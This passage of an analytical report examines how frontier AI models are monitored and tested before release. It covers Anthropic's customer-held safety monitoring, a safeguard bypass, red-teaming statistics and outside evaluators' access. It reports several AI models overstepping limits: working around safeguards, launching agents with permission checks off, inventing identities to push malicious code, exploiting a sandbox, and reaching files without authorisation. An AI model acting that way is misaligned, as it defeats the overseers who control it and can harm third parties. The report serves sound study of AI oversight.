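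The firms also objected to Anthropic's employees reviewing flagged conversations. Strict rules may govern who can see privileged legal advice, non-public information or drug safety reports, and even a careful reviewer at Anthropic would be an outsider. Many firms already had staff with the training and clearance to review the conversations, and wanted them to do it instead.

A company could also face these problems without choosing to use Fable 5. Forrester warned that any software supplier could switch to the new model overnight, before its customers had assessed the risks. It advised companies to ask their suppliers which models they use and where the data goes, and to add stricter data terms to their contracts.

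### The hidden safeguard and the suspension

While companies were considering the retention rule, outsiders raised two problems with Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had been open about the main safeguards. The system could pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tell the user it had done so. Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless requests.

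Another safeguard at first gave users no notice. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* says early users worried that the model might be less effective at work on advanced language models, such as pre-training, training across many machines, or designing AI chips. Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days.

A hidden safeguard can make a customer's test misleading. An engineer who gets a poor answer about training software can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard has weakened the answer. Her company might reject a model that would have suited its other work. If she reports the answer as a fault, the developer's support staff may waste time looking for a bug. Honest customers need to know what they are testing, although the argument for secrecy is that each notice about a safeguard helps an attacker work out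 where the limits are.

Research associated with Amazon, which sells access to Claude through Bedrock, described a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. A government order followed, and Anthropic suspended the model for about 18 days.

Some experts doubted that the bypass was serious. That depended on how many kinds of request it worked for, and whether it gave attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had reported finding no universal jailbreak before launch, and a narrow bypass would not contradict that. Forrester had predicted that security teams would soon be sharing prompts that avoided the switch to Opus 4.8. A bypass was therefore unsurprising, and was not by itself a strong reason to withdraw a model.

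The suspension was serious for customers because a company that had already put Fable 5 into a live product would have had to return to an older model at short notice, and many companies need weeks to replace a model. Forrester had described Fable 5's safeguards as a control that businesses depend on but do not operate. A business that tests its own product thoroughly can still lose the model because of a fault in a part it can't inspect.

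### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers store the monitored data themselves. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that future launches could also combine a new model with changes that address customers' concerns, because a more capable model was no longer enough on its own.

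Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Eight members of a security group for large financial institutions helped decide who should hold the data and the keys, what automated systems could see, and when a person could look at the data. These customers knew their legal duties well, but Help Net Security cautions that they were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their views may not represent the whole market.

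Suppose a bank uses EFS and a thief steals one of its API keys, the codes that let software send requests to Claude.

The bank has already set aside storage in its own Amazon or Google account. When the thief sends a request, EFS writes an encrypted record there. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The system then deletes its own temporary copies. The 30-day requirement still applies, as Metz reports, but the bank now keeps the data instead of Anthropic doing so.

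The bank also controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the log of who has opened the data. Its staff still cannot simply read the records, because EFS stores them in a protected format. According to Anthropic's documentation on customer-managed keys, about an hour after a customer disables its key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data. The bank could therefore disable its key to shut Anthropic out, though this would presumably stop the monitoring too.

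Automated software then scans the stored records for patterns. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the cloud provider operates the safeguards on Bedrock and on Google's own version of the service. The software looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database. It might detect that the bank's key, normally used for mortgage letters, is suddenly being used to ask about weaknesses in network software.

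If the software detects a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case and makes it available to the bank. The report lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious conversations, but contains no prompts or answers. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the bank's security team then reviews those conversations and reports back to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic had described the flags as going directly to customers. By November, Metz had reported that Anthropic would also receive an alert, without access to the related data.

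Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Staff time may cost more. If the bank has 200,000 sessions a month and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, the security team will have 20 false alarms to investigate each month. A large bank can manage that, but a law firm with forty lawyers may have nobody trained to do it.

### What Anthropic can still learn

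Under EFS, Anthropic can count alerts by type and ask customers which ones were real. Suppose customers confirm 30 of 100 alerts and dismiss the rest. Anthropic would know that most of its alerts were false, but its engineers could not read the 70 conversations to find out why. It has also promised not to train its classifiers on the data. To fix the detection software, it would need customers to explain their decisions in some detail.

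A customer's reviewer may judge a case better than Anthropic could. A bank, for example, can check whether someone who asked about network weaknesses was a thief or an employee authorised to test its defences. This advantage grows when agents start other agents. In CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, a specialist says that a model provider has few standard ways to find out who is responsible for an agent's requests. The company running the agent is more likely to find out, provided it has kept good records.

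The customer may also have reasons to say little. A bank wants to stop a thief, but its lawyers may advise silence if the flagged person is a senior employee. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the Safety Case warns the people Anthropic wants to catch. Anthropic therefore still needs its own alert. It has kept some other protections. Real-time classifiers still check every request, and under Anthropic's *Covered Models* the company can withdraw a customer's temporary ZDR arrangement after misuse.

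Attacks that use several companies' accounts are harder to detect. Anthropic originally argued that it needed to store data to compare activity across time and accounts. A scan of one bank's storage can compare that bank's accounts, but can't connect them with a stolen key at an insurance company. Anthropic would have to make that connection from the alerts, and might miss it if neither company's traffic looked suspicious enough on its own to trigger an alert.

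EFS is also a poor way to find ordinary faults, because its scans look for serious misuse and dangerous actions by agents. If the model tells a lawyer that it has read a missing appendix, that would not be grounds for a Safety Case. An agent that breaks into a database might trigger one, but Anthropic would not be able to read the session to find out why the agent did it. Anthropic's researchers could do this when Mythos Preview misbehaved in their colleagues' sessions, and they used those sessions to build better tests.

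The system covers only some of a customer's use. On Anthropic's platform, it applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard way for software to use Claude. Exame reports that it does not automatically cover files uploaded through a separate service, the results of large batches of requests, or sessions in Claude Managed Agents. Businesses would need to check these limits, since they often worry most about confidential documents and long agent tasks.

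### Use by December 2026

EFS was still in beta in December 2026. Anthropic had opened the public beta to eligible customers on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated the system privately, according to Abdullahi. The beta was available on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, but not yet to Microsoft customers.

In late November, Anthropic still applied the June rule, requiring 30 days' data retention for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the newer Fable 5.2 unless a customer qualified for an exception. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the change did not apply to subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

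Anthropic had also given eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models while they waited for EFS. On Amazon's services, this covered customers' internal use until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. For these customers, Anthropic did not store the data it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. It may have judged that established companies posed less risk, but thieves can steal their credentials too.

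Commercial pressure probably influenced the decision. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced EFS. The beta opened days after the share sale. EFS may still be a better system, even if Anthropic had commercial reasons for responding to customers' complaints, but nobody outside the company has published evidence on how well it detects attacks. The customers Anthropic quoted in September praised the control EFS would give them over their data, and none described an attack it had caught.

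The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August 2026, which also let customers store the monitored data on their own infrastructure. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* likewise compares EFS with OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI offered this choice shortly before Anthropic did, which may have made Anthropic's June rule harder to defend to customers.

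Metz reports that OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models and is testing a stricter approach, private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. If businesses adopt it widely, OpenAI will depend even more on automated checks and on what its customers choose to report.

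## How customer testing differs from red-teaming in coverage and incentives

Customers come across faults while working, whereas red-teamers look for them on purpose. The two groups therefore tend to find different faults, and they have different reasons to report them or keep quiet.

### The chance of seeing a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of all sessions with a model. The chance that a single session is free of it is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance that n sessions are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

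1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If all forty of the law firm's lawyers each run ten sessions a day for five days, the trial will include 2,000 sessions. A model that deletes a signed original once in 10,000 sessions has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of doing so during the trial.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the firm needs enough sessions to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions, the firm needs about 30,000 sessions, which would take fifteen weeks.

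Someone also has to notice the fault. If the lawyers notice only one deletion in ten, the detection rate is p/10, and the firm needs ten times as many sessions.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that it appears in 2,000 sessions | Sessions for a 95% chance | The same, if users notice one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
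| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 300,000 | 3 million |

A developer can use the same rule to interpret a trial in which nothing went wrong. After n clean sessions, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3/n of sessions. The firm's 2,000 clean sessions would rule out a fault that appears more than once in about 670 sessions, or once in 67 if the lawyers miss nine cases in ten. A model that deleted files once in 1,000 sessions could easily pass the trial, and after general availability it might delete files thousands of times a day.

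Testing with more customers helps, but only if someone combines their reports. Twenty firms of this size would run 40,000 sessions in a week, with about a 98% chance that the deletion happens to at least one of them. If people notice one case in ten, the chance that anyone notices falls to 33%. A firm that notices will probably see it only once, and may blame a careless employee.

The formula assumes that every session is a random draw from the same pool, but real customers differ too much for that. Suppose the model misreads a cancellation clause only in contracts scanned in two columns. Such contracts appear in 1% of sessions worldwide, and the model misreads one in 100 of them, so the overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. A firm whose whole archive is in two columns has a 95% chance of seeing the fault within 300 sessions, while a firm with no such contracts would not see it in a million.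 A varied group of customers can therefore reveal faults that a larger but more uniform group would miss.

Customer testing turns up common faults quickly. Parrott and Shipper, two writers at the newsletter company Every, had Claude Fable 5.1 for about a week before its launch on 1 September 2026. In *Vibe Check* (2026), they report that the model wrote 1,288 words when they asked for 1,000 and pulled 43 quotations when they asked for between eight and 12. In one check, five of 27 quotations were not in the source. At that rate, anyone who compares about 15 quotations with the original has a 95% chance of catching an invented one, but most people don't compare them.

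### Why red-teamers find rare faults sooner

A red-teamer can create the conditions in which a fault is likely. Let c be the share of ordinary sessions in which those conditions arise, and r the chance that the model fails when they do. Then:

p = c × r

Suppose a model deletes original files only when someone asks it to free up space in a folder full of near-identical files. That request comes up in one customer session in 1,000, and the model then deletes an original one time in ten, so a deletion occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions of normal work. A red-teamer who suspects the problem sets up such a folder and makes the request every time. This raises the rate to 1 in 10 and gives a 95% chance of seeing a deletion within about 30 sessions.

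After 100 attempts, the red-teamer will have a fair estimate of r but still won't know c. If people run a million sessions a day and one in 1,000 involves such a folder, the model will delete about 100 originals a day. If only one in a million does, the model will delete one every ten days. The developer needs figures from real use to tell these cases apart, and can get them from monitoring, replayed conversations, or customers who count how often they ask for such work.

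Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, differ widely between simulated tests and monitored use. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation of cybersecurity work, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that this test doesn't predict behaviour in the real world. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safeguards or launching other agents with their permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two figures count different things, so their ratio would be meaningless. The simulation is useful for comparing two models under pressure, and the monitoring for estimating how often staff will encounter problems.

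The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found problems in very few sessions. Ticong reports that it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cybersecurity safeguards, and it said the setup did not reflect commercial use. If 8% of runs go wrong, a tester needs fewer than 40 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an unauthorised action, whereas a bank using the model with its safeguards on might not see one for years.

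The largest public red-teaming exercise is probably the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025). Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings, trying to make them break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making improper payments. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The researchers then turned the strongest attacks into a test for 19 models, and nearly all the agents broke the rules on most tasks within 10 to 100 attempts.

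About 3% of the attacks in the competition worked. That rate doesn't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary sessions, because ordinary users aren't trying to fool them. It also understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can try again after failing. The study is strong evidence that such an attacker would get through, but a competition can't show how many customers would encounter one.

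A red-teaming exercise that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In its June 2026 launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. AISI had made progress towards one within what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". The 3/n rule doesn't help here because it treats all hours of testing as equivalent. Testers' skill and access matter more than the number of hours, so an hour of AISI's work is not equivalent to an hour of a hobbyist's.

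Red-teamers work from ideas about what might go wrong, often taken from faults in earlier models, so they can miss faults that nobody anticipated. For example, they are unlikely to test a scanned two-column document unless a similar one has already caused trouble. Customers bring in such documents without setting out to test them.

Deliberate testing is usually the only practical way to find the rarest faults before launch. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Its replay method would have a less than 10% chance of catching that failure in a run of a million conversations, and any group of early customers has far fewer than a million in a week.

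### How long outside testers have

Outside evaluators often get no more time with a model than customers do. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results, and advises readers to check the original documents. METR, which appears several times in the list, is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work by themselves.

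| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | less than a week |
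| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. None of the evaluators in the table is known to have had that long. METR may have come closest with GPT-5, which it received on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. The evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether METR kept access until the release. Many developers never disclose these periods, so those in the table may not be typical. miclchen points out that an evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch has less than seven days to test it, because the developer needs the results before making its decision.

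Three working days is enough for a targeted check but not for a broad search. If five people each ran 30 sessions a day, they would complete 450 and have about a 4% chance of happening on a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions. They have to choose their targets well or automate the work. The short window limits a customer less, because a customer such as a law firm already has the contracts and lawyers it needs for testing, while an evaluator may need a week just to build a new test.

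### What each tester stands to gain

Coverage limits what a tester can find. Whether the developer and the public then hear about a fault depends on money, contracts and the tester's hopes for future work.

| | Business customer | Hired red-teamer | Government tester | Developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The customer, unless the trial is free | The developer | Taxpayers | The developer |
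| Who chooses the tester | The developer, sometimes with officials | The developer | The government, but the developer grants access | The developer |
| Gain from reporting a fault | A better tool, which competitors get too | A fee, a reputation and perhaps more work | Success in its public task | Fewer failures after launch |
| Freedom to publish | Whatever the early access terms allow | Whatever the contract allows | Its own reports, within its agreements | Whatever managers approve |
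| Power to delay a launch | None, but it can refuse to use the model | None | Usually informal | Yes, if managers agree |

Business customers want early access mainly because it gives them a head start. Anthropic describes customers checking whether a new model is ready to go to their own users "the moment" it launches. A company that sells an app builder or a legal assistant can then offer the new model on the first day, while competitors outside the trial are just starting their tests. Even a few days' lead can be valuable in a market where buyers compare products every time a new model appears, so a company that wants to be invited again has some reason to be easy to work with.

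A customer can report faults and still be easy to work with. A developer has good reason to invite back a customer who sends precise, private bug reports, but it may be less willing to invite back one who complains to journalists or asks for a delay that would hold up everyone else.

Developers don't always choose the customers alone. Three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to approved partners, Constantin described the Trump administration as dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). A company whose access depends on both officials and the developer has to protect its relationship with each.

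#### Endorsements

Developers often use early customers' comments to advertise the model. The Fable 5 announcement reported that Stripe, the payments company, had moved a 50-million-line program to a new version of some of its code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. It also included comments from customers with early access. Red-teamers appear further down the page, in a passage about attempts to break the safeguards. Readers therefore learn about the model's strengths from customers and its possible failures from red-teamers, although the customers had presumably found faults too.

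The comments are probably sincere, but the developer selects them. If 30 companies try a model and each has a 30% chance of being delighted, the developer will have at least five delighted customers to quote about 97% of the time. A page of five glowing comments would look much the same whether most testers loved the model or were disappointed.

The customers benefit as well. A comment in a launch announcement puts a small company's name in front of a very large audience, and praise for the model also reflects well on any product built on it. Bolt.new's vice president of marketing was one of the people who praised the model's reasoning in Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 trial. Anthropic mentions in the same account that some of the feedback was less than glowing, but quotes none of it.

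Every is a useful exception because it sells subscriptions to people who want to know which model to use, which gives it good reason to publish faults. It published several in Fable 5.1 on launch day, though its verdict was still very favourable and it had not run its own safety tests. Anthropic claimed that the model was less likely than Mythos 5 to disregard constraints. Parrott and Shipper could add only that it sometimes kept working after a colleague had interrupted to ask what it was doing. They treated this as a gap in following instructions, but a red-teamer might have considered it an important finding.

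#### Confidentiality and liability

A company with access to an unreleased model normally has to keep what it learns confidential, at least until launch. It can tell the developer about a fault but can't warn other companies or ask whether they have seen it too. If three of twenty customers each see the model delete a file, each knows about one odd incident, and only the developer can recognise a pattern. Early access terms are usually private, so outsiders can't check whether a customer that has said nothing was free to speak.

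Confidentiality also makes some reports possible. The law firm would be very unlikely to admit that an AI model had deleted its client's signed originals if the developer might repeat the story publicly, but it can describe the mistake frankly in private.

The firm's own liability also affects what it checks and how it reports faults. If a memo with an invented court decision reaches a judge, the judge will blame the lawyer who signed it, so the firm has a strong reason to check the model's work during testing. But a written report of a fault is also evidence that the firm knew about it. If the firm keeps using the model and a client later loses money, the client's lawyers could ask to see that report. The firm's own lawyers may well prefer a phone call, which is much less useful to an engineer trying to reproduce the problem.

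#### Red-teamers, officials and staff

Finding a serious fault is a success for a hired red-teamer, and a bug bounty may pay nothing without one. This creates a mild temptation to exaggerate small faults, but the developer can check a report by reproducing the fault. The developer's control over the next contract is a more troublesome pressure. A red-team company is unlikely to hide a jailbreak, but it might soften its overall judgement of the model or stay within the questions the developer asked.

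Outside evaluators have a formal role that customers lack. Anthropic says their input contributes to its judgements about systemic risk and its launch decisions. One partner that tested Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but still published it. A customer's report of the same behaviour might also have led to changes in the model, but the public would have been much less likely to hear of it.

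Government testers don't depend on the developer for money, and they can publish reports that embarrass it, as AISI did when it reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. They do depend on the developer for access, because testing before release is voluntary in Britain. Their influence on a launch is mostly informal, but it can be substantial, as American officials showed with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

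The developer's own staff have the best access to the model. Their employer suffers if a dangerous model is released, but it also faces pressure to release from its launch date, competitors and investors. When OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the company released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

AISI depends on developers for access to their models. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September 2026, although similar American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

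The published evidence suggests that Anthropic was not punishing a critic, although the decision came only weeks after AISI's report on Mythos 5. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Later in the month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

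Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the policy may have been that AISI could test a model only after the American review. That would leave AISI little or no time to test a model that launches soon after the review. It is still unclear why AISI could test Mythos 5, which had also gone through an American review, but not its successor.

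At least one business, the newsletter company Every, had the underlying model before launch. It was trying out Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards, in the last week of August. No published account shows that any customer had Mythos 5.1 before 1 September, when Anthropic opened it to approved organisations. Every could therefore report that the model was too wordy, but the British government's specialists could not test how it would behave with its cybersecurity safeguards relaxed.

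The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the version Every tested would block most of the work that makes Mythos 5.1 dangerous. Other outside groups, including METR, also tested the model. But Every's week of testing was no substitute for AISI's work. Ticong notes that Anthropic had earlier given government researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information. Anthropic then changed its defences in response to their findings, according to Ticong. AISI can still test a model after release, but its findings would come too late to affect the launch.

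### Whether customers' losses make them report faults

One reply to doubts about customers' incentives is that customers have more at stake than red-teamers. A red-teamer who misses a fault suffers no immediate loss, but a law firm that misses one may lose a client, and a company that has built its whole product on a model may go out of business. Such customers have strong reason to test thoroughly and complain about the faults they find. Unlike red-teamers, they can also threaten to take their business to another developer.

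This argument holds well for faults that are common, easy to see and harmful to the customer. Companies such as Bolt and GitLab work hard at testing models because they would suffer if their products broke. That incentive explains why customers are so good at finding regressions.

A customer can protect itself without telling the developer. If a law firm finds that the model deletes original files, it can quickly switch off file deletion in its own system. A company that sells software built on the model can write a workaround, and may prefer not to report the fault, because competitors who haven't found it will have a worse product.

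Reporting also takes the customer time, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a useful report takes a lawyer three hours, worth $1,200 to the firm. The fault costs the firm $5,000 a year, and the report has a 10% chance of getting it fixed. The firm can expect to save $500, so it is better off not writing the report. If 1,000 firms have the same problem, though, the report is worth $500,000 to them together. A very large customer that loses $200,000 a year to the fault could expect to save $20,000, so it would write the report. The developer will therefore hear more about the problems of large companies, unless it makes reporting easier or pays for good reports, as a bug bounty does for jailbreaks.

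The argument is weakest for harm that falls on other people, because the customer suffers little or none of it and may be pleased with the result. When a backdated amendment takes away a supplier's right to cancel, the lawyer who asked for the amendment is satisfied, and the supplier is not the developer's customer. An agent that uses a colleague's credentials to finish a job on time saves its user some trouble. A red-teamer instructed to look for such behaviour has a reason to report it whoever is harmed.

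### Who can stop a launch

A customer can refuse a faulty model, as Bolt does, but it can't stop the launch. No developer in the seven cases has publicly said that it delayed or cancelled a launch because of what customers found in a trial. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 trial mentions no delay. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update partly because of user feedback, but only after releasing it to everyone. Developers may have postponed other launches for this reason without saying so, since it is awkward to announce that customers found a problem with a model the developer still plans to sell.

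In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports the decision, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was already under pressure. That same month, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, as Business Standard reports. Shelving the model was still expensive, and it shows that a developer will sometimes act on bad results from its own tests.

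OpenAI's testers knew what the model was authorised to do, checked whether it stayed within those limits, and worked for the company that could cancel the launch. A customer in a week-long trial might have praised the same model's persistence after it finished a difficult job by using a system it had no permission to enter.
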